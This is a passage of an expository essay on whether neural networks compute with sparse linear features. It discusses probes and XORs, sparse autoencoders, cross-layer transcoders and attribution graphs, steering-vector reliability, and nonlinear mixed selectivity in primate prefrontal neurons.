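The numbers $s_a$, $s_b$ and $s_x$ determine how much the activation vector varies along each direction. Marks calls this variation salience. A simple probe measures the activation vector along the line between the average vectors for $a$ true and $a$ false. In the training data $X = A$, so this line has direction $s_a u_a + s_x u_x$ and the reading is $A(s_a^2 + s_x^2)$. When $b$ is true, $X = -A$ and the reading becomes $A(s_a^2 - s_x^2)$.

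If the two saliences are equal, the reading is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $s_a$ is twice $s_x$, the reading keeps its sign and 60 percent of its strength. If noise limits the probe to 99 percent accuracy in training, its accuracy on new data would then be about 92 percent. If $s_a$ were five times $s_x$, that accuracy would be about 98 percent. Probes can therefore work well on new data even when XORs are readable, but the XORs still lower their accuracy.

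Marks's data roughly fit this account. "Not" lay mainly along the direction of greatest variation and "Alice" along the third, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth direction on. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

Truth probes transferred less well from affirmative statements to negated ones. In affirmative statements, "this is true" and "this would be true without any 'not'" always agree, so a probe trained only on those statements can't distinguish the two properties. Because the properties always disagree in negated statements, and the second has a prominent direction of its own, this is the case where the calculation predicts serious failure.

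Newgas gives another reason why probes might find basic features more readily than XORs. In the dense circuit described earlier, a probe can compute XOR by adding the outputs of the two groups of neurons that have one positive and one negative weight, subtracting twice the output of the group with two negative weights, and multiplying the result by 20/3. The probe weights this requires are about 2.4 times as large overall as those needed to read one of the inputs. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes, which favours reading an input over reading XOR, although some penalties can have the opposite effect.

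Basic features may be more salient partly because networks learn them earlier. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that in networks trained to compute both easy features and hard ones such as XOR, the easy features accounted for more of the variance. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that training on the hard feature first narrows this gap but doesn't close it. XOR can also be computed in several ways, such as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". These produce different patterns of activity, which spreads the variance over more dimensions.

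Those networks needed the hard features for their task, so low variance doesn't show that a feature is unused. Salience can explain why a probe generalises, but we can't use it to determine which XORs are features.

### What sparse dictionaries should show

The three explanations predict different results for a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer:

| Explanation | Latents | Where a probe could read the XOR | Effect of removing the XOR signal |
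|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental by-product | No stable latents for the combination | Mostly in the reconstruction error, if the signal is small | Little or none |
| Many weakly correlated features | Many latents with other meanings, each contributing a little | In the reconstruction | Scattered changes related to those other meanings |
| Deliberate computation | Latents for the combination that recur across seeds and dictionary sizes | In a few latents | Specific changes on tasks that need the XOR |

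Even if the model had learned to compute the XOR of $a$ and $b$, a dictionary might not have a single latent for it. It could have one latent for "$a$ without $b$" and another for "$b$ without $a$", which sum to the XOR. But such latents aren't good evidence on their own that the model learned to compute the XOR, because absorption also produces them. For example, the latent for words starting with S that stayed off on "short" was in effect a latent for "starts with S and isn't 'short'".

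Researchers would therefore have to test whether the latents behind an XOR probe affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) did this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they matched the probe's direction, then separately by how sensitive the model's answers were to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 percent. Removing latents that ranked highly in both changed up to 27 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for an equal number that ranked highly only in the first and 1 percent for random latents. If Marks's XOR of "Alice" and "not" is a by-product, nearly all the latents behind its probe should rank highly only in the first.

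## Whether feature circuits and interventions reproduce behaviour

If a network computes only with features, a circuit built from features should reproduce its behaviour with nothing else added. Sam Marks and colleagues built such circuits in 2024 and called them sparse feature circuits. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of a language model's attention and MLP layers and on its residual stream. They estimated how strongly each latent affected a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and kept the latents with the largest effects.

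The circuits also included the reconstruction errors as separate parts. Shi and colleagues report that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, while removing those in the attention and MLP layers did less damage. The circuits therefore depended on uninterpreted activity. This counts against the completeness of those dictionaries, although better dictionaries might have turned some of the errors into latents.

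### Replacing the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's state at one point but doesn't explain how the network gets from one state to the next. A transcoder does more, because it takes over the work of an MLP layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

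$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{k \le l} D_{k \to l}\, f_k$$

Here $\hat{y}_l$ is the reconstructed MLP output at layer $l$, $f_k$ contains the values of the latents that read from layer $k$, and the columns of $D_{k \to l}$ are the atoms those latents write to layer $l$. The largest transcoders had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. They also fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale activation vectors between layers, at their values in the original run. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but the error terms and fixed values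 guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence for the features. The match also holds only for that prompt because the error terms are specific to one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

With everything else fixed, the total input to a latent $t$ is a simple sum:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

An attribution graph shows sources and targets as nodes. A source $s$ can be an earlier latent, a token in the prompt or an error term. The link from $s$ to a target $t$ is the product $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's value and $w_{s \to t}$ is its weight. For example, suppose a latent that promotes the word "Austin" receives 1.0 from a "Texas" latent, 0.6 from a "say a capital" latent and 0.4 from an error term. The graph then explains 80 percent of the "Austin" latent's input. It can't trace the other 20 percent further back because the error term has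 no incoming links.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links between nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up each node's influence on the output along all paths and discard the least influential nodes. Their default settings remove about 90 percent of the nodes and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20 percent. They then manually group latents with similar roles, because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

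### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

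In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activated a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both fed a group that promotes "Austin". The graph also had direct links from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas.

These links describe the local replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the original model. They had labelled and grouped the latents before measuring the effects. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" group made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

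In the most informative test, the researchers suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The result is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step and uses it to find the capital. It doesn't show that each state has a single direction, since the researchers changed groups of latents. Some replacements that weren't US states also had to be activated more strongly to change the answer.

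Lindsey and colleagues judged that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. Even in those cases, they estimated that they had explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### How much the features reproduce

The strictest test is to run the replacement model without error terms, because an error in an early layer then changes the input to every later one. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 percent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts by using only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. However, the replacement model kept the original attention layers, which made it easier to match the original.

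An image model gave a more favourable result. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP layers of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell] with transcoders and added no error terms. On 512 prompts, the altered model's images were qualitatively the same as the original's, but not identical. A similar image is easier to produce than the same word, since small errors throughout a picture don't necessarily change what it shows.

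Two other scores measure how much of an attribution graph depends on error terms. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from error terms, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels along paths without error terms. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated both scores for Qwen3-8B-Base, using a transcoder that activates exactly 360 latents per token and can distribute them freely among the 36 layers. They compared it with three other designs on the same 100 prompts. The table includes the design closest to the 2025 method, which uses a penalty to limit the number of active latents.

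| Model and transcoder | Completeness | Replacement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| 18-layer model, cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, cross-layer with penalty | 0.897 | 0.589 | Zhuo and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, cross-layer with 360 latents | 0.902 | 0.617 | Zhuo and colleagues |

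In each study's best case, almost 40 percent of the influence still passed through error terms. This doesn't show that progress stopped between 2025 and 2026, because the newer study used a different model and a dictionary with only about 1.2 million latents. Its transcoder left 27 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and doubling the number of latents reduced this error by about 11 percent. If that trend continued, halving the error would take about 76 times as many latents.

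The cross-layer design raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61 but barely changed the completeness score. Shi and colleagues suggest that this is because its paths are shorter, averaging 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, and so have fewer chances to pass through an error term. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If each step avoided error terms with a probability equal to the completeness score, whole paths would avoid them 60 percent of the time in the cross-layer graph ($0.80^{2.3}$) and 40 percent in the other graph ($0.78^{3.7}$), which is close to the replacement scores.

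Shorter paths are easier to follow but may leave out steps that the network takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph reduced the chain of Copenhagen latents to latents in the first layer and didn't show the reinforcement. If the original model does reinforce the concepts over several layers, the cross-layer graph describes it less accurately despite its better score.

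Error terms sometimes hide the cause of a behaviour. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for software to steal passwords, the model refused. The researchers could see the latents involved in the refusal, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they couldn't trace what had triggered it.

The need for error terms is clear evidence that current dictionaries are incomplete. It is weaker evidence against the strong feature hypothesis, because larger dictionaries improve the scores, though by shrinking amounts.

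### What the graphs leave out

Even a perfect replacement score would leave attention unexplained. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The attribution graph shows that the prediction depends on the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to that word. In multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the right answer but not how it identified that answer.

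Feature circuits do not yet explain attention, but this gap in the method is not evidence against the strong claim. Attention compares one activation vector with another, and if both are sums of features, the comparison is a sum over pairs of features. Ameisen and colleagues propose explaining attention this way, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

Inactive latents cause a similar problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question, and latents for familiar people and known answers suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question therefore involves latents that are off, but the standard graph shows only active ones. Researchers can add inactive latents by hand, but they first have to guess which of the millions matter.

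Many latents are also too narrow to represent the variable a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no latent active on all of them. Larger dictionaries had even more specific latents. Feature splitting and absorption could cause this even if the model had a single "say 'during'" direction. Circuits for the same behaviour may therefore use different latents on different prompts.

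The strong claim requires circuits that hold across prompts. Researchers could in principle read these circuits from the fixed weights between latents, but many large weights connect latents that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens, probably because the latents' directions overlap by accident. Ameisen and colleagues could understand most of the connections when they restricted the analysis to latents active on simple addition problems, but they found general circuits hard to interpret in most other areas.

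### Whether edits have the predicted effects

A graph is more convincing if it predicts the effects of changing the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off, one at a time, every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later latents. The size of the effect had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. Part of this agreement may be automatic. With attention fixed, changing a latent almost certainly produces the direct effects in the graph, because both follow from the same weights. Indirect effects and changes in the model's answer are better tests.

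The researchers also made matching changes in the original and local replacement models and compared the results. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared difference was about 40 percent of the squared size of the change, and the discrepancy grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries seemed to do slightly worse, though under the strong claim we would expect them to do better as they approached the true features. Holding the rescaling factors constant may account for many of the errors in the size of the changes, so we can't attribute this result entirely to the features.

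For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 disrupted the last digit but largely preserved the size, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The model would get a final 8 if it added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a final 9 should give 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the two pathways but not this explanation of how the model chooses the last digit.

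Many of these edits were also unusually strong. Setting latents to zero often had too little effect, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. Latents are never negative in normal use, and reversing a latent's sign moves the activation vector twice as far as removing it, possibly into a state that the model never produces by itself. Ameisen and colleagues suspect they needed such large changes because their latents captured only part of each mechanism. If so, the edits are evidence that the latents matter, but also that other parts of the network contribute to the same mechanisms.

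### Steering and detection with single latents

The best-known edit is still the one from 2024 that made Claude 3 Sonnet turn its answers to the Golden Gate Bridge. Shi and colleagues point out that Templeton and colleagues adjusted the strength of such edits by hand and presented selected successes. The demonstration is therefore good evidence for a bridge direction, but it doesn't show how often steering with latents works or how it compares with other methods.

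AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025), made that comparison for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. In its detection test, a method had to recognise whether a text contained a concept. Shi and colleagues report that five methods trained on small labelled datasets did better than sparse autoencoder latents. Linear probes and the difference between average activations with and without the concept were among the best. The autoencoder used for the smaller model was trained on a different version of that model, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

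For steering, a language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero, so a method couldn't score well by making the model repeat "bridge" in broken sentences. Asking for the concept in the prompt did best, with an average score of 0.894, and steering with autoencoder latents scored much lower.

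Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested probes in four conditions where sparse autoencoder latents might have an advantage: few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels and test data unlike the training data. Probes built on latents did better on some datasets, but ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better on average in all four conditions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in 2025 that autoencoder probes were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

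These results weaken the case for a practical use of dictionaries, but they don't refute the strong claim. The successful probes are directions, so their success supports the weak claim. A concept that a researcher names may correspond to several of the network's features, and then no single latent should match it. The comparisons also don't measure how well dictionaries find concepts that nobody thought to name.

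A latent can fail to detect a feature even when its dictionary atom matches that feature. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Bal on synthetic data, in which 22 known features each closely matched an atom in the dictionary. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matching latents never activated when their feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded one, up to 17 never did. Switching off such a latent would have no effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature.

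### Why steering vectors are unreliable

Steering is also inconsistent when researchers calculate directions from labelled examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun (2025) tested such directions in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun subtracted the activations for the answer that didn't show the behaviour from those for the answer that did, then averaged 250 of these differences to get the steering vector.

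Braun then added this vector to the activations on 500 new questions per dataset and measured the change in the score of the matching answer relative to the other answer. Braun also recorded how often steering changed this relative score in the wrong direction. A vector can work on average and still have the opposite effect on many questions.

Two geometric measurements predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. One was how closely the individual differences aligned with their average. For example, the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the average (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the average (1, 0), but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with it. In the second pair, moving activations along the average misses most of what distinguishes the two answers.

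The other measurement was how well the steering direction separated activations for matching and non-matching answers:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along the direction, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With the same averages but standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Behaviours whose two groups were better separated were easier to steer.

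Braun concludes that models often represent behaviours nonlinearly, and that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the representation poorly. The measurements fit both this explanation and a linear one. A dataset with one label might contain questions that depend on different features. Each feature could have its own direction, as the strong claim requires, while the average matched none of them. Dividing the datasets into more uniform groups of questions could help decide between the explanations. If the differences then agree closely within each group, the original label was probably too broad.

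Braun also calculated steering vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. This could happen even if the behaviour had only one feature. Two vectors that each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the feature's direction, and otherwise have nothing in common, would have a similarity of only 0.49 with each other. Both would steer the behaviour equally well, but each would also add something irrelevant. Successful steering therefore shows that a vector contains something the model uses, but doesn't show that the vector is the model's own feature direction.

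A failed edit is even harder to interpret, because the direction may be wrong or the edit may be so strong that it takes the model outside its normal range. Braun notes earlier findings that strong steering can make text worse. A failure suggests that the concept isn't linear only if these problems have been ruled out. A nonlinear edit that works where careful linear edits fail, as in the small recurrent networks that store position as magnitude, would be better evidence.

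### Partial explanations without the strong claim

Defenders can reply that circuit tracing doesn't need the strong claim. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, which need only the weak claim. They also expect better methods to replace cross-layer transcoders. The Sacramento experiment would show an intermediate step even if half of the model's other computation were nonlinear or hidden in error terms.

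Some later studies aim for partial explanations. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) builds graphs that show only how a reasoning model's computation differs from that of the model it came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats "pragmatic" and "ambitious" interpretability as separate approaches.

This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't help when researchers find nothing. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned rhyming words in about half the poems they investigated. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant latents. A search for deception that found nothing would leave the same doubt. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their methods could easily miss a dangerous computation, so failing to find one would be only slight evidence that a model is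 safe.

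## Mixed selectivity in prefrontal neurons

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and decisions, respond to several aspects of a task at once. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. It may contradict the strong feature hypothesis, which describes activity in terms of separate features, depending on how the neurons combine these aspects.

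### Pure, linear and nonlinear selectivity

Suppose a monkey sees object A or B and performs either a recognition task or a recall task. The table gives invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for three neurons.

| Selectivity | A, recognition | B, recognition | A, recall | B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

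Only the object affects the pure neuron. In the linear mixed neuron, object B adds 10 spikes and recall adds 5, and neither effect depends on the other. The nonlinear mixed neuron responds strongly only to B during recall, so no sum of an object effect and a task effect can reproduce its rates. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* applies this distinction to real neurons by fitting each neuron's firing rate as a sum of two effects, then testing whether the fit also needs an interaction term.

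Linear mixing is compatible with a sparse linear code, because the strong feature hypothesis allows feature directions at any angle to the neuron axes. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) point out in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* that rotating a code made of pure neurons produces linear mixed neurons without changing what a linear readout can do.

Unlike rotations, some linear mixtures make the original variables harder to decode. If two neurons respond to variables $a$ and $b$ with $a + 0.9b$ and $0.9a + b$, both mostly carry the sum. Recovering $a$ means taking 5.3 times the first response minus 4.7 times the second, which makes the noise about seven times as large as in a pure neuron. Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma showed in 2015 that when neurons mix their responses to several objects, the individual objects can become much harder to decode, often reducing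 accuracy more than a large increase in neural noise would. A code can lose accuracy in this way and still be perfectly linear.

With only pure and linear mixed neurons, however many, the four conditions in the table lie on a single plane. Adding the nonlinear neuron moves one of the four points off that plane, so a linear readout can compute XOR, as adding an AND allowed earlier.

Nonlinear mixing seems to be common in recordings. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, linear mixed neurons make up only a marginal share, so rotation can't explain most of the mixing. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the two regions in macaques during a working memory task. Nonlinear mixed neurons were more common in the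 prefrontal region, where more cells became selective during a trial.

### Why mixing helps a simple readout

In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that nonlinear mixing is useful in itself. Training a monkey on one demanding task engages around 40 percent of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. If each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of prefrontal neurons after two or three tasks.

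Their main argument concerns the neurons that receive prefrontal activity. They model each of these neurons as a linear readout, a linear probe with a threshold. The number of different yes-or-no responses a readout can learn grows exponentially with the dimension of the activity. Dimension means the number of independent coordinates needed to locate the average activity vectors for all the conditions, plus one for their offset from zero.

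With $n$ variables that each take $k$ values, there are $k^n$ conditions, and nonlinear mixing can give each condition its own dimension. A population of pure neurons gets only $k - 1$ dimensions from each variable, so its maximum is

$$n(k-1) + 1$$

For $k$ variables with $n$ values each, neural activity can span at most $n^k$ dimensions with nonlinear mixing and $k(n-1) + 1$ without it. (Fusi and colleagues give $nk - 1$ for the second case, which is the same only for two variables.) For three variables with four values each, the maximum is 64 dimensions with nonlinear mixing and 10 without it. The pure neurons still carry all the information about the condition, but a linear readout of them can't produce most of the possible responses.

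With a high-dimensional code, an animal can learn a new task by adjusting the readout weights, not the mixed neurons. It doesn't have to learn the mixing, because random connections to nonlinear neurons can produce it. The fruit fly's olfactory system may work this way. The brain could therefore represent many combinations before any task requires them. That idea is more plausible for an animal that has to learn new tasks throughout its life than for a language model, where it seemed a strained explanation for the XOR of "true" and "banana".

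### Counting dimensions in a memory task

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Fusi, Miller and others tested whether prefrontal activity has this many dimensions. They analysed recordings of 237 neurons from two monkeys that had learned to remember two objects and their order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three. After a delay, the monkeys either judged whether a new sequence matched the old one (recognition) or looked at the two objects in the right order (recall). With the two tasks, this makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. One neuron responded mostly to objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after object C.

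Noise makes it hard to count dimensions directly, because random fluctuations push points off any plane. The researchers counted classifications instead. There are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, ways to label each of the 24 conditions "yes" or "no". For a given labelling, they trained a linear readout on some trials and tested it on others. If $N_c$ is the estimated number of labellings that a readout can learn, the dimension is

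$$d = \log_2 N_c$$

This formula is only approximate below the maximum. With four conditions on a plane, 14 of the 16 labellings work, so the formula gives 3.8 instead of 3. It is exact at the maximum, because every labelling works only if the conditions occupy as many dimensions as possible.

In the delay after the second object, the estimated dimensionality reached 24. For simulated neurons with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise, it stayed below 8, the limit for pure selectivity in this task (three dimensions for each of the two objects, one for the task and one for the offset).

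The 237 recorded neurons did not reach the maximum, so the researchers enlarged the population with resampled neurons. They made these by relabelling the objects, for instance by treating a recorded neuron's response to A as a new neuron's response to B. They checked that this added no artificial dimensions, and relabelling can't turn a linear neuron into a nonlinear one. But the method depends on the assumption that the brain contains neurons with the same response patterns for other objects. So 24 is an estimate for a larger population, and a few strongly nonlinear neurons could contribute a lot to it.

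The same study tested how much information remains without pure selectivity by adding noise that gave each neuron the same average response in both tasks but preserved the differences between individual conditions. A linear readout could still decode which task the monkey was doing, with accuracy that started at chance and rose as the monkey had more objects to remember.

Accuracy rises during the trial because the number of conditions grows. If the average activity is the same for both tasks, no plane can separate them perfectly, but with enough dimensions a plane can put all but one of the conditions on the correct side. The best possible accuracy is therefore 50 percent with the two conditions before the first object, 87.5 percent with the 8 conditions after it, and 96 percent with all 24. So a neuron that looks uninformative when researchers average over the other variables can still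 help decode the task.

### Fewer dimensions on error trials

If the monkeys depend on the extra dimensions, they should make more mistakes when those dimensions are missing. The researchers checked this for the recall task, which has 12 conditions, using the 121 neurons with enough error trials. The dimension of the neural activity was close to 12 on correct trials and clearly lower on error trials. A readout identified both objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they saw.

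Subtracting the nonlinear part of each neuron's response removed the difference between correct and error trials, while subtracting the linear part left it intact. Errors were therefore associated specifically with weaker nonlinear mixing.

This is better evidence of use than a probe can provide, but it is still a correlation. A lapse of attention could disturb both the mixing and the monkey's answer. To show that the mixing matters, an experiment would have to change only the nonlinear part, much as researchers edit a language model's activation vectors. The closest evidence that Fusi and colleagues cite comes from amphetamine, which is a crude intervention because it acts on the whole brain. A moderate dose separated the high-dimensional components of prefrontal activity more clearly, and a higher dose had the opposite effect.

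### Generalising to new conditions

High-dimensional activity limits generalization. If every condition has its own unrelated activity vector, learning the right response to one condition doesn't help a readout respond to the others. In 2013, Omri Barak, Rigotti and Fusi studied the trade-off between discrimination and generalization in model neurons with random connections. Neurons that respond to few inputs distinguish similar inputs well but respond less consistently to noisy versions of the same input. In the realistic cases they analysed, the best compromise was for each neuron to respond to about a tenth of the inputs.

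*Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* makes a similar argument about the roughly 2,000 cells that encode odours in a fruit fly. With one cell per odour, the fly could represent only about 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever its cell failed to respond. Some overlap between the cells that respond to different odours also helps the fly treat similar odours alike.

Bernardi and colleagues found that a neural code can have many dimensions and still generalise. They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. Each of four images required the monkey to hold or release a button and led to a reward or no reward. All of these rules changed from time to time without warning, creating two contexts. The four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these divisions correspond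 to context, reward and action.

The researchers measured how accurately a linear readout could make each of the 35 divisions. They also trained readouts on some conditions and tested them on others. For example, they trained a readout to identify the context on rewarded trials, then tested it on unrewarded ones. They call a variable abstract if its readout passes this test.

Just before an image affected the neurons, readouts averaged 70 to 75 percent accuracy across the 35 divisions, significantly more than a code of separate features that generalised equally well would allow. Yet context and the previous trial's reward were abstract in all three areas, and the previous action was abstract in both prefrontal areas.

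This is possible, for example, when the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ lie at the corners of a square with one corner lifted slightly off the plane. XOR becomes readable but is much less salient than $a$ or $b$, so readouts for $a$ and $b$ still generalise, as in the earlier calculation for probes. Most of the activity in such a code is a sum of separate features, so counting dimensions alone can make it look much less linear than it is.

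Before the monkeys made mistakes in this experiment, readouts of context generalised less well in all three areas, by 6.5 to 10.7 percentage points, but their ordinary accuracy did not change significantly. Errors were therefore associated with a less abstract code, whereas in the memory task they were associated with a code that had fewer dimensions. Neither abstraction nor high dimensionality seems to be best for every task.

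Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small artificial network to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even and as large or small. Linear readouts of its last hidden layer averaged 96 percent accuracy across all 35 ways of dividing the digits, but only the two divisions it was trained to output were abstract. The task did not require the other 33, so high-dimensional activity in a brain area is weak evidence that the brain uses every combination a researcher can read there.

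The amount of mixing may also change with experience. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* compares a model with random nonlinear mixing to one in which neurons represent only what the task needs. As monkeys learned an XOR rule, their prefrontal activity moved from the first model towards the second. Mixed neurons can support generalisation in people too. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze*, recorded neurons during a pursuit game and found mixed responses to gaze direction and the positions of the player, prey and predator.

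### Neurons that fall into categories

Some frontal neurons may encode single variables rather than random mixtures. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in valuing options, in rats making decisions. They report that the neurons fell into distinct types. One type, which sends its output to the striatum, carried only the integrated value of the decision. They propose that frontal neurons form a "sparse and overcomplete representation" of the features relevant to their region. This is close to the strong feature hypothesis, with individual neurons representing the features.

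Neurons can also be dedicated to conjunctions. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to find a reward whose location was given by the XOR of a remembered cue and a visible one. Neurons towards the back of the cortex mixed the cues nonlinearly, each responding to a single type of trial. A relatively small number of them accurately represented the direction of the reward.

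Distinct types of neuron seem to be uncommon across the cortex. Lorenzo Posani, Fusi and colleagues analysed public recordings of more than 14,000 neurons from 43 areas of the mouse cortex. Neurons within an area rarely fell into distinct categories, except in areas that receive sensory input. In every area, a linear readout could divide the task conditions in almost every possible way. These results are evidence against the idea that frontal neurons are usually atoms, but the strong claim could be true even if they aren't.

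### An atom for each conjunction

Nonlinear mixing is harder to fit into a sparse linear code. A defender can reply that a dictionary may include atoms for conjunctions, such as "B during recall". Here is what that would take in the memory task with 24 conditions:

| Atoms in the dictionary | Number of atoms | Active at once | Maximum dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each object in each position, and each task | 10 | 3 | 8 |
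| The same, plus every pair of these | 38 | 6 | 19 |
| One for each complete condition | 24 | 1 | 24 |

If the estimate of 24 dimensions is right, atoms for single variables and pairs of variables are not enough, and the code must also distinguish combinations of all three. A dictionary with one atom per condition can do this, just as one atom per data point can fit any set of vectors. High dimensionality therefore doesn't refute the strong claim's equation.

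The defender needs a much larger dictionary. With ten variables of four values each, separate features require 40 atoms. Adding all the pairs requires another 720, and an atom for every complete combination requires 1,048,576. Like the nine-atom dictionary of coloured shapes, the largest one would lack atoms for new combinations, so it couldn't explain why a readout trained on some conditions works on others.

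The recordings by Bernardi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which separate features account for most of the activity and a limited set of conjunctions accounts for the rest. Such a code could still be sparse if downstream neurons use only a few of the conjunctions. If they use a large share of the high-order ones, a sparse list of features describes the code poorly, even if it fits the activity well. Nobody knows which conjunctions they use, because the recordings only show what a readout could learn.

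### What a few dozen conditions can show

The memory experiment rules out the theory that prefrontal activity is a sum of separate contributions from the first object, the second object and the task, since the dimension of such a sum could not exceed 8. But this conclusion depends on the variables that the experimenters chose. The nonlinear neuron in the first table would count as pure if "B during recall" were a basic variable in the brain, just as "true without the 'not'" may be a basic variable in a language model when researchers call it an XOR.

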